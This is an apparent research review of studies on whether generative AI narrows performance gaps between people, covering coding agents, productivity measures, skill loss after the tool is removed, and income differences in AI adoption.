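*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports that who gains most depends on skill with AI itself. Anand and Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves how large language models work. One group studied with only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other used anything except language models, for at least three hours a day over three days. Both groups then took an exam with one page of notes. The exam measured what students had learned, so it doesn't directly test levelling, which concerns people's work while they have the tool.

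The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%. "AI interaction competence" predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, while university grades and prior knowledge did not clearly do so. Anand and Idan define this competence as skill at writing clear requests, checking the answers and refining them. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill, which resembles the "machine fluency" that helped people instruct negotiating agents.

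If this is right, AI could weaken one hierarchy and create another, but the evidence is thin. Anand and Idan describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, as students' self-ratings in one place and as an inference from behaviour in another. The exam was about language models, so students who were good at using them may already have had an advantage. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group, which may have distorted the comparison.

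The experiment also tested a remedy. Some beginners with ChatGPT received a list of the main topics and a suggested order for studying them. They scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out. Students with little AI skill seemed to benefit most from the list. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The evidence for the list's benefit is weak (the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10), but it suggests that an hour of preparation by a teacher could offset some of the difference in skill.

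### Why the results differ

The next table compares the tasks on four features that could explain these results. Nobody has measured the features on a common scale, so the entries are judgements based on how the researchers describe each task.

| Task | Self-contained? | Does the tool do it well? | Can weaker users judge the output? | Must they choose and act on advice? | Gap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
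| Business email, Argentina | Yes | Yes | They rarely need to | No | Mostly closes |
| Opening messages, Alibaba | Mostly | Usually | Partly | A little | Narrows in chat length |
| Article plan, IG Group | Mostly | Yes | Yes | A little | Closes |
| Finished article, IG Group | No | Partly | Marketers can, technologists can't | A little | Closes only for marketers |
| University debate | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Widens |
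| Running a business, Kenya | No | Sometimes | Often not | Yes | Widens |

The gap closes most where the tool can do the whole task and the person can hand in the result unchanged. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that

assisted result = *w* × the person's own result + (1 − *w*) × the tool's own result

where *w* is how much of the outcome still depends on the person. The gap between two people then shrinks to *w* times its original size. For the Argentine experiment, *w* would be 0.139/0.548, or about 0.25, and the assistant working alone would score about 1.66 on the scale in the first table. Participants who relied on it heavily scored about 1.9, so the formula is roughly right there.

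The formula also predicts that someone who is better than the tool will do worse by relying on it. It doesn't apply to the Kenyan entrepreneurs, because advice alone earns nothing and their results depend on which suggestions they follow. On the email, where *w* was about a quarter, the person's own ability made only a modest difference, but judgement can matter a great deal when a person decides how to act on the AI's output. People who expect those with good judgement to gain more from AI can therefore accept the Argentine result and still be right about running a business.

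Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others. The experiments at Boston Consulting Group and IG Group both tested whether the task matters by varying the task and keeping the tool the same. But planning an article differs from writing one in several ways, and IG's employees always planned first, so the IG experiment can't show which difference explains the results.

The claim that weaker users can't tell good output from bad is mostly an inference from interviews at IG Group and from what Kenyan owners said they had changed. Alibaba's data allow a more direct check and give the claim little support. The best agents used 19.7% of suggestions that identified the problem correctly and 15.5% of those that didn't. The weakest agents used 40.4% and 37.0%. Both groups were only slightly more likely to use a correct suggestion, by 4.2 percentage points for the best agents and 3.4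 for the weakest. However, the agents made these decisions in a few seconds, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to cut prices.

The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) similarly reports that people with less expertise often gain more because they have more room to improve, but that expertise can help people evaluate and adapt what AI gives them. It adds that experts may find AI hard to fit into established routines, which seems to have happened to Alibaba's best agents.

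To better test whether poor selection explains the Kenyan result, researchers could give weak and strong owners the same advice and have an experienced adviser choose which suggestion to follow for a random half of them. If the weak owners with an adviser caught up, poor selection was the problem. If they didn't, the cause was more likely money, skill in carrying out the advice or the business itself. Researchers could test the role of money by giving another group enough to carry out whatever they chose.

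None of these experiments used a model from 2026. A model that writes publishable marketing copy might remove the barrier IG Group's technologists faced, because they could safely use its text unedited. Better models might help low-performing Kenyan business owners less, unless the models also learned enough about each business to recommend one course of action and explain why the obvious one would fail.

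### What the experiments hold fixed

Lichtinger points out that experiments hold tasks fixed. Employers, however, can change who does what. If AI lets marketing specialists write articles as well as web analysts do, a company might give the articles to marketing and move the analysts to harder work, which could open a new gap between the two groups.

The experiments also equalise access. Everyone in the Argentine AI group had the same model, with the report already loaded, and the Kenyan owners got free, unlimited use. Anand and Idan banned paid ChatGPT subscriptions. Outside an experiment, some people pay for a stronger model, some use a free one, and others don't use AI at all.

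Finally, these experiments show little about whether better work leads to better pay. The Argentine participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards, but Cruces and colleagues ranked each person only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third received the full amount, the middle third half and the bottom third nothing. Lower-education participants with AI therefore earned the same on average as those without it, even though they scored 1.24 standard deviations higher.

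## Whether levelling survives the move to AI agents

The experiments on gaps between people mostly tested assistants. An agent carries out more of the steps itself, so it could remove the differences that assistants left, or it could make results depend more on how well each person directs it. Software is the best field for studying this because programmers have used several generations of AI tools since 2022 and their work leaves detailed records.

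Those records measure work at different stages. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code. A pull request is a request for colleagues to review a larger piece of work and merge it into the main version. A release is a numbered version of the program that people can use.

### Code completion

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, originally only suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials started in 2022 and 2023 and included 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

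Only the Microsoft trial had data on experience. Pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had joined more recently than the median and by 13% among the rest. They rose by 40% in junior positions and 7% in senior ones. Gaps this size would amount to strong levelling, but the estimates are imprecise because developers' output varies so much from week to week. If the two tenure groups had gained equally, a difference as large as the one between them would still turn up about one time in five. Past output, the measure closest to ability, provides even weaker evidence of levelling. Developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the trial gained 33% and the others 24%, a difference that could easily be chance.

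Other data from the same period point the other way. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by American developers. When the researchers compared each American developer's output over time, going from no AI code to 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits among experienced developers and no clear change among those early in their careers. Yet AI wrote 37% of the code of people who had just joined GitHub, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

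The move to agents can't explain this disagreement, because both studies cover code completion and, in the later years, chat assistants. The disagreement may partly come from how each study measured AI use. Cui and colleagues compared people who had been offered Copilot with people who had not. Daniotti and colleagues tracked how much of a person's code came from AI, and a beginner who lets AI write functions they would have written anyway increases that share without making more commits. The Microsoft trial is better evidence of cause because it was randomised, but its results by experience are too noisy to settle the matter.

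### The first agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in Cursor, a popular code editor. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that Sarkar compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with 8 similar ones that didn't. The first group merged 39% more code after the agent became the default, and developers didn't undo noticeably more of it.

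Experienced developers accepted more of the agent's work. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, even among people with similar roles and seniority. With code completion, less experienced people accepted more, and in the Microsoft trial the less productive developers accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions. Experienced developers were also more likely to start by asking the agent for a plan or an explanation instead of code.

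Experience may therefore matter more when people write instructions for an agent than when they accept or reject a line of code. But the difference is modest. If a typical developer accepted half of the agent's work, one with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53%. Acceptance is also not the same as productivity. Experienced developers might get better code because they ask for it more clearly, or they might just be quicker to recognise acceptable code.

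Experts did not always benefit from the tools of that period. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers could use AI on a randomly chosen set of the tasks, and they took 19% longer on those. This resembles how Alibaba's assistant disrupted its best customer-service agents. The trial had no beginners, so it can't show whether AI narrowed the gap between beginners and experts.

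That slowdown was measured with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The same research group, METR, began a second trial in August 2025 with newer agents. METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it would have saved the most time. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

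### Coding skill and domain expertise

The most detailed evidence on who succeeds with agents comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. To find out whose sessions went well, the researchers had a Claude model read each transcript and rate the person's expertise at that task, from novice to expert. The model based its rating on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice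 when it mishandles an unusual case. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice.

The strictest measure of a good result is "verified success". A session counts only if the model classified it as achieving what the person set out to do and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as a passed test or a commit. The researchers compared sessions from the same month that had the same kind of work, the same subject and a similar estimated value.

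| | Novices | People with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the difference is between novices and people rated intermediate. Experts did only slightly better than intermediates. This fits Autor's expectation that people with a foundation of skill but no elite training can gain a great deal, and it counts against the idea that agents mainly benefit the most skilled people.

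A person's occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Both groups improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap in verified success stayed the same. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software engineers. Managers did slightly better than the engineers, though they may be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

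Anthropic concludes that agents make a coding background less important, while domain expertise still helps. The agent substitutes for coding skill because it decides which files to change and what to write in them. It complements domain expertise because a person who understands the problem can give it more to do. A typical instruction from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice. This is what the theory of judgement as a complement predicts, except that the benefit of expertise levels off once a person is competent.

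Success in a session also doesn't show how well the person understood the result. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Claude's ratings are the weakest part of the Anthropic study. Claude rates both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a clear, orderly exchange could lead it to overrate both. The researchers checked the ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, but not against what people did with the code afterwards, so they don't know whether anyone used it. Anthropic is also studying its own product, and the finding that a lawyer can program almost as successfully as an engineer helps to sell it.

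The rating also doesn't separate domain expertise from technical knowledge as cleanly as the conclusion suggests. The study's example of an expert is someone who knows a program's code and technical environment in depth. When the task is to repair a database, understanding the problem is much the same as understanding the software. The accountant's case shows that a person can have one kind of knowledge without the other, but not how common that is.

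The comparison between occupations has a different problem, because Anthropic reports shares of code-producing sessions for each occupation without adjusting for differences in the tasks or the people. A lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent probably knows more about computers than most lawyers, and may pick easier tasks than an engineer would.

Everyone in the data used AI, so the study can't measure levelling directly. Experts can still outperform novices when both use AI, even if AI has narrowed the gap between them. Suppose that without AI a novice would have succeeded at 1% of programming tasks and an expert at 20%. If AI raised these rates to 15% and 33%, the expert would still succeed more than twice as often, but the ratio would have fallen from 20 to 2.2.

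### Three generations compared

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses one method to compare three generations of AI coding tools: code completion, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a finished pull request. It combines the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on when each person started using AI. Most of the agent users in the sample started in 2025.

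The researchers matched each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI. Some 21 to 30 weeks after people started, code completion had raised commits by 36%. Interactive agents added 109% and autonomous agents another 34%, for a total of about 180%.

People often try a new tool when they are about to start a burst of work, which would exaggerate these figures. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits hardly changed in the long run after people bought a GitHub subscription, but rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may have caused that rise, but even if it were all due to timing, it would explain only a small part of the effect of agents.

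Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, the largest percentage gain of any quarter, and by 62% in the most active quarter. Applying these percentages to each group's average gives a rough idea of the two gaps.

| Commits a week | Least active quarter | Most active quarter | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before interactive agents | 0.4 | 20.7 | 52 | 20 |
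| With interactive agents | 1.3 | 33.5 | 26 | 32 |

With agents, the relative gap halved, while the absolute gap grew by more than half. With code completion, where the gains were 85% and 21%, the relative gap shrank by only about a third by the same calculation. Measured by the relative gap, levelling therefore increased with the move to agents.

But activity is not the same as ability. The least active quarter includes excellent engineers who rarely publish code, and someone who made one commit every two weeks can triple that by spending an extra evening on a hobby project. Users of completion tools were also more active before adopting them, averaging about 18 commits a week, compared with about 6 for agent users.

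### Why the studies disagree

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review from November, finds no consensus on how experience affects the gains from AI assistance. Five of the studies it covers suggest that junior developers gain more. For senior developers, some studies report smaller gains, some find no clear effect, and one finds a decline. Another finds that only experienced people benefit. The main studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement.

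| Study | Tool and period | Who is compared | Outcome | Who did better with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Completion, 2022–23 | Newer and longer-serving staff | Pull requests | Newer staff gained more, but uncertain |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Completion and chat, to 2024 | Early-career and experienced | Commits | Only the experienced gained |
| Sarkar | Agent, 2025 | Years of experience | Agent code accepted | The experienced accepted more |
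| Anthropic | Agent, October 2025 to April 2026 | Rated expertise | Success in a session | Intermediates and experts succeeded more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Completion and agents, from 2022 | Earlier activity | Commits | The least active gained more, in percentage terms |

Much of the conflict over agents arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Demirer and colleagues measured the change in how much people produced, while Anthropic measured how often people succeeded with the tool. A beginner can produce three times as much code as before and still fail more often than an expert. The two results would conflict only if Anthropic had found that expertise mattered more with an agent than without one, and its data can't show that.

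The groups also differ. Years of experience, seniority, past activity and understanding of the task are separate characteristics, and an agent's effect can vary differently with each. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when the company rolled out Claude Code and a similar GitHub agent. Users merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, although they already had other AI tools in their editors. These users weren't typical engineers, because people were more likely to try the GitHub agent if their colleagues used it or if they already submitted a lot of code.

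The effect of newer tools is harder to isolate. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, notes that no study it covers changes the model while keeping experience and task difficulty the same. Demirer and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of better models from that of practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025. The effect didn't rise among the first users of code completion, whose model didn't change during the period. Better models therefore seem to account for much of the gain, but the researchers didn't report whether the new model helped weaker or stronger developers more.

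Employers' hiring decisions may also affect later comparisons between junior and experienced workers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that AI-assisted programming reduces junior hiring relative to experienced hiring in coding-heavy roles. If firms hire only the most promising beginners, juniors will look better on average even if no individual has caught up.

The evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between people in writing code, but that those who understand what the code should do keep an advantage. The evidence for the narrowing is weaker, because Cui and colleagues' results by experience are imprecise, and Demirer and colleagues counted commits without checking their quality. A better test would give the same tasks to people with different coding skill and domain knowledge, randomly assign each person one of several agents or none, and have outside experts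 mark the results. The most recent data on developers in these studies end in April 2026, before the current models came out.

### From code to products people use

Writing code is only one part of making software. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for coding and six for deciding what to build, testing it and finding users. An agent that did the coding instantly would still leave six days of work, so the developer could finish at most 67% more projects.

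Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in the GitHub data. The table gives the increase at each stage.

| | Code completion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Code completion and interactive agents together raised commits by 180% but releases by only about 30%. AI often writes longer code than people do, which could account for some of the large increase in lines of code, but longer code can't explain why releases rose so much less than pull requests.

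To estimate how tight the bottleneck is, the researchers treat each stage as combining the output of the stage before with human work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the human work stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA^ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and *σ* is how easily more of that material can replace human work. The values that best fit the completion data are 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, so *ρ* is −3. Doubling the input then raises a stage's output by 43%, and unlimited input raises it by only 59%. The gain shrinks again at each later stage. There are five steps from lines of code to releases (one of them, the number of files changed, isn't in the table), so by this formula an unlimited supply of code would yield only about 9% more releases.

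Interactive agents exceeded that, at 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, such as putting together a pull request, and that the bottleneck is moving towards review, release and distribution. They describe their model as highly stylised, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Its 9% limit applies to tools that only write code, and would not apply to an agent that could also test, review and publish software.

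About 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month through early 2025. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's releases over their first three months didn't rise in any of these stores, as measured by downloads or, for iPhone apps, by the number of ratings. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

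This is a serious problem for the claim that anyone can now build a business. Agents let many more people build a product, but a business also needs customers, and the new apps as a group haven't attracted more. The optimists' argument about bargaining power has the same problem, because an app that nobody uses doesn't help a programmer refuse an employer's bad terms.

More developers may have found a small audience, each with fewer users on average. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number reaching that mark rose by a third. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether most of the new apps are poor or whether good ones go unnoticed among so many. If most are poor, better agents could help. If the limit is people's attention, better agents will mean even more apps competing for it, and the companies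 that run the stores' search and recommendations will have more influence over who succeeds.

Two limits of the data also give reasons to expect better results than these. The data include barely a year of apps from the agent period, and a product can take longer than that to gain users. App stores also leave out software that people write for themselves or their employers. A lawyer's script that finds missing clauses in a folder of contracts may save hours every week without appearing in any store.

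Domain experts may gain most from that kind of software, because they already have a use for it. An accountant with 200 clients can offer them a new tool next week, while a newcomer who builds an equally good one still has to find a first client.

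## Whether people keep the ability when the tool is taken away

An accountant who gives 200 clients a tool built by an AI agent will eventually have to fix it. If the accountant understands how the tool works, losing access to the agent is an inconvenience. If not, the accountant depends on the agent's supplier.

Suppose someone's work was worth $100 a day before AI and is worth $200 with it. A sole supplier of the AI could charge at most the difference between what the person's work is worth with it and what it would now be worth without it, because at any higher price the person would earn more working alone.

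| After a year of using AI | Value of a day's work without it | Most a sole supplier could charge a day |
|---|---|---|
| The person has learned from it | $140 | $60 |
| The person's skill is unchanged | $100 | $100 |
| The person's skill has declined | $70 | $130 |

Competition could push the price far below these limits, but a person whose access ends would still lose the amount in the last column each day. All three people produce the same with AI, so measuring their assisted work wouldn't show how their unaided abilities differ. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), using people's results with AI to predict how well they would later do alone gave an overestimate of 0.22 correct items a minute.

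When a tool is taken away, people's performance may only fall back to its earlier level, so a fall doesn't prove that they have lost skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore compares how well people decide without the tool after using it with how well they would have decided if they had never had it. Deskilling means that they decide worse after using it.

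### The follow-up in Argentina

In the study by Cruces and colleagues, the assistant closed about three-quarters of the education gap on the business email. The researchers removed it as soon as participants had finished that task. Participants then had to explain the root cause of the problem to the imaginary boss, who hadn't read the email, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report.

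In the follow-up, lower-education participants who had been given the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. For higher-education participants the gain was 0.071, which could be chance. The education gap was 0.200 among people who had been given the assistant and 0.300 among the rest, but that difference could also be chance. Some of the gain therefore lasted after the assistant was taken away, but it's unclear whether the narrower education gap did.

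The gain came from the root-cause question, and the multiple-choice answers didn't improve. Someone who had just read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it without having learned to diagnose anything. Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" rather than calling this learning, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

Among participants who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer than the median on the email scored 0.732 standard deviations above people who had used little help and little time. Those who worked quickly scored only 0.065 above that group. People who spent longer with little help also did well. But participants chose how long to spend, and someone who took care over the email probably took care over the questions too.

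### Learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a skill while AI helps them use it for the first time. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

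The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned to find errors by fixing them without help.

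They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
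| Repeatedly had it check and fix code | 4 | 24% |

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group without AI averaged 67%, so people who used the assistant to understand the code lost little or nothing. These groups are tiny, though, and better programmers may simply ask better questions. Participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible.

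*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with similar results, in which the researchers controlled how the AI behaved. They gave GPT-4 to some of nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils. The trial ran in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost. Pupils with an ordinary chat version got 48% better grades on practice problems than pupils without AI. Once they lost access, their grades were 17% lower than those of pupils who had never had it. Another version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm to grades.

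### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant, preloaded with the answers, for a series of fraction or reading problems. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

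| Last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers, so more of them stayed in than weak participants without AI. The second trial instead used a test taken before anyone had AI. The effect on problems solved then shrank from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the rise in skipping could be due to chance.

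In each trial, the extra skipping accounts for at most about half of the extra failures, even if people would have solved every problem they skipped. The rest probably reflects missed practice rather than forgetting, because 15 minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions.

How people used the assistant mattered here too. In the second trial, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes it less likely that the hint-seekers were better at fractions to begin with, though they may have been more motivated.

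### Help with the work or delegation of it

AI can also leave people knowing more. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026). Students who were allowed to use AI, almost always GPT-4o, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without AI. Some students broke the rules on that test, which may explain about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, though the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.068). Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI.

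The students who had AI write for them scored 1.50 standard deviations above the control group on their first essays, but 0.14 below it on essays they wrote alone a week later. This group had only about six students. Six experiments, including the one in Turkey, provide better evidence that delegation itself causes the loss, because they randomly steered people towards different uses of the same tool. According to Contractor and Reyes, later scores improved in four of these experiments when the tool or the instructions made people do more of the thinking.

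The studies also tested different things. In Argentina, participants answered questions about a problem the assistant had just solved for them, so remembering its answer was enough. AI had also done the work for the programmers and the fraction solvers, but they then had to apply a skill that the group without AI had been practising.

Incentives may also matter. The studies in Argentina and at the American college, which found gains, rewarded participants for answering correctly without AI, while the programmers and the fraction solvers received a flat fee. In the college experiment, only 9% of AI users purely delegated the work, whereas most of the fraction solvers asked the AI for answers. People seem to use AI as a tutor when they have a reason to learn, but they have little reason to learn in a workplace that rewards only finished work.

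It isn't clear whether weaker or stronger people keep more of the ability when the tool is taken away. In Contractor and Reyes' model, students let AI write an essay when its version is good enough compared with their own. Weaker writers reach that point sooner, so those whose work improves most with AI could learn the least. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The Argentine result suggests the opposite, since the clear gain was among people with less education.

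### Months and years

Most of these experiments gave people AI for less than an hour and tested them immediately. A loss that appears after ten minutes might disappear by the next day, or it might grow with daily use. The tools were chat assistants from 2023 to 2025, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents leave people with even less to do.

Longer studies exist, but they weren't randomised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The fall was mostly among those who finished their homework fastest, and AI users who took as long as other pupils scored the same as them in exams. The college experiment may have found gains because it held study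 time fixed, whereas many students outside a laboratory use AI to finish early.

Pupils who never learn a skill are in a different position from professionals who lose one, and the best-known evidence about professionals comes from colonoscopy. After several centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the patients. The paper proposes introducing a tool to teams in random order and testing them without it during the rollout.

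People who learned their job before AI can fall back on their own skill. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI depend mainly on these people, and that those who start now may never develop the same judgement. It argues that AI could be an excellent tutor, but that people probably won't use it as one because they ask for answers and commercial products supply them. ChatGPT and Claude do have learning modes, but users have to choose them, and people on a deadline have a reason not to.

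### Calculators and electricity

Few people can do long division quickly, and almost nobody generates all their own electricity, yet calculator makers and power companies don't dominate them. Practising a skill that a machine does better also takes time that people could spend on something new. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) argues that judging AI by speed is like judging electricity by how fast it turned the machines in an old steam-powered factory. In its survey of 331 Microsoft developers, about 37% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before. Without AI they would no longer be able to do that work, but they are still better off than if they had never had it.

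People can rely on calculators safely because they own them, so the maker can't charge them more for later use. Many companies also make calculators that give the same answers. Households often can't choose which company's wires bring them electricity, but the utility's duty to serve and regulators' limits on its prices protect them. Since these protections differ, AI wouldn't need every one of them.

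AI would resemble the calculator if people could run a good enough model on hardware they controlled, or could switch between rival providers without rebuilding their work. A programmer who can't code unaided would then depend on AI but not on any particular company. Being able to switch would not help if all the providers raised prices or withdrew access together.

AI would resemble electricity if providers had to serve everyone on stable, published terms and give users enough notice of changes to find a replacement or relearn the work. Windsurf had less than a week to replace most of its Claude capacity. A company needs less notice if its staff can still do the job by hand, even slowly.

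Neither comparison accounts for the need to check AI's work. A calculator is so rarely wrong that its users hardly need to check it, but a programmer has to notice when AI's code is faulty. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind at finding faults. Some skills also matter because others build on them. Liu and colleagues note that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator.

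Where a power failure would be dangerous, as in hospitals, people keep generators rather than rely only on the electricity supplier's good behaviour. A hospital could similarly keep an AI model on its own machines and have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice.

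## Whether smaller performance gaps reach use, hiring and pay

Experiments with AI assistants equalise access to the tools. Outside experiments, weaker workers have to take up AI, learn to use it well, find an employer who still wants them and get paid for their better work. A failure at any of these steps can stop AI's levelling effect from changing incomes. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, calls everything between having a tool and getting value from it the "adoption margin" and argues that experiments leave it out by design.

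### Who uses AI

In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked Americans whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months, and it published the results in April 2026. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the answer was yes for 76.7% of households earning $150,000 or more and 40.2% of those earning under $25,000. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) gives 77% and 42%, and describes them as shares of adults who had used AI themselves.

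The difference in wording matters because richer households often contain more adults. If every adult had a 40% chance of using AI, independently of the others, some use would be reported by 40% of one-adult households, 64% of two-adult households and 78% of three-adult households. Household size could therefore produce a large gap in use between rich and poor households even if rich and poor individuals were equally likely to use AI.

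Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed 7,209 of the individual responses. After they allowed for age, education, sex, race, remote work and living in a city, but not household size, the gap in AI use between the highest and lowest income groups shrank from 37 percentage points to 21. Below $50,000, income made no clear difference to use. About a third of the non-users who gave a clear answer had deliberately opted out of AI, and richer and poorer non-users were about equally likely to have done so.

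Ford and Ford conclude that education and skill hold people back more than price does. Their data support this for whether people try AI at all. But they count someone who asked a free chatbot one question the same as someone who pays for the strongest model and uses it all day, so price could still affect how much people get out of AI.

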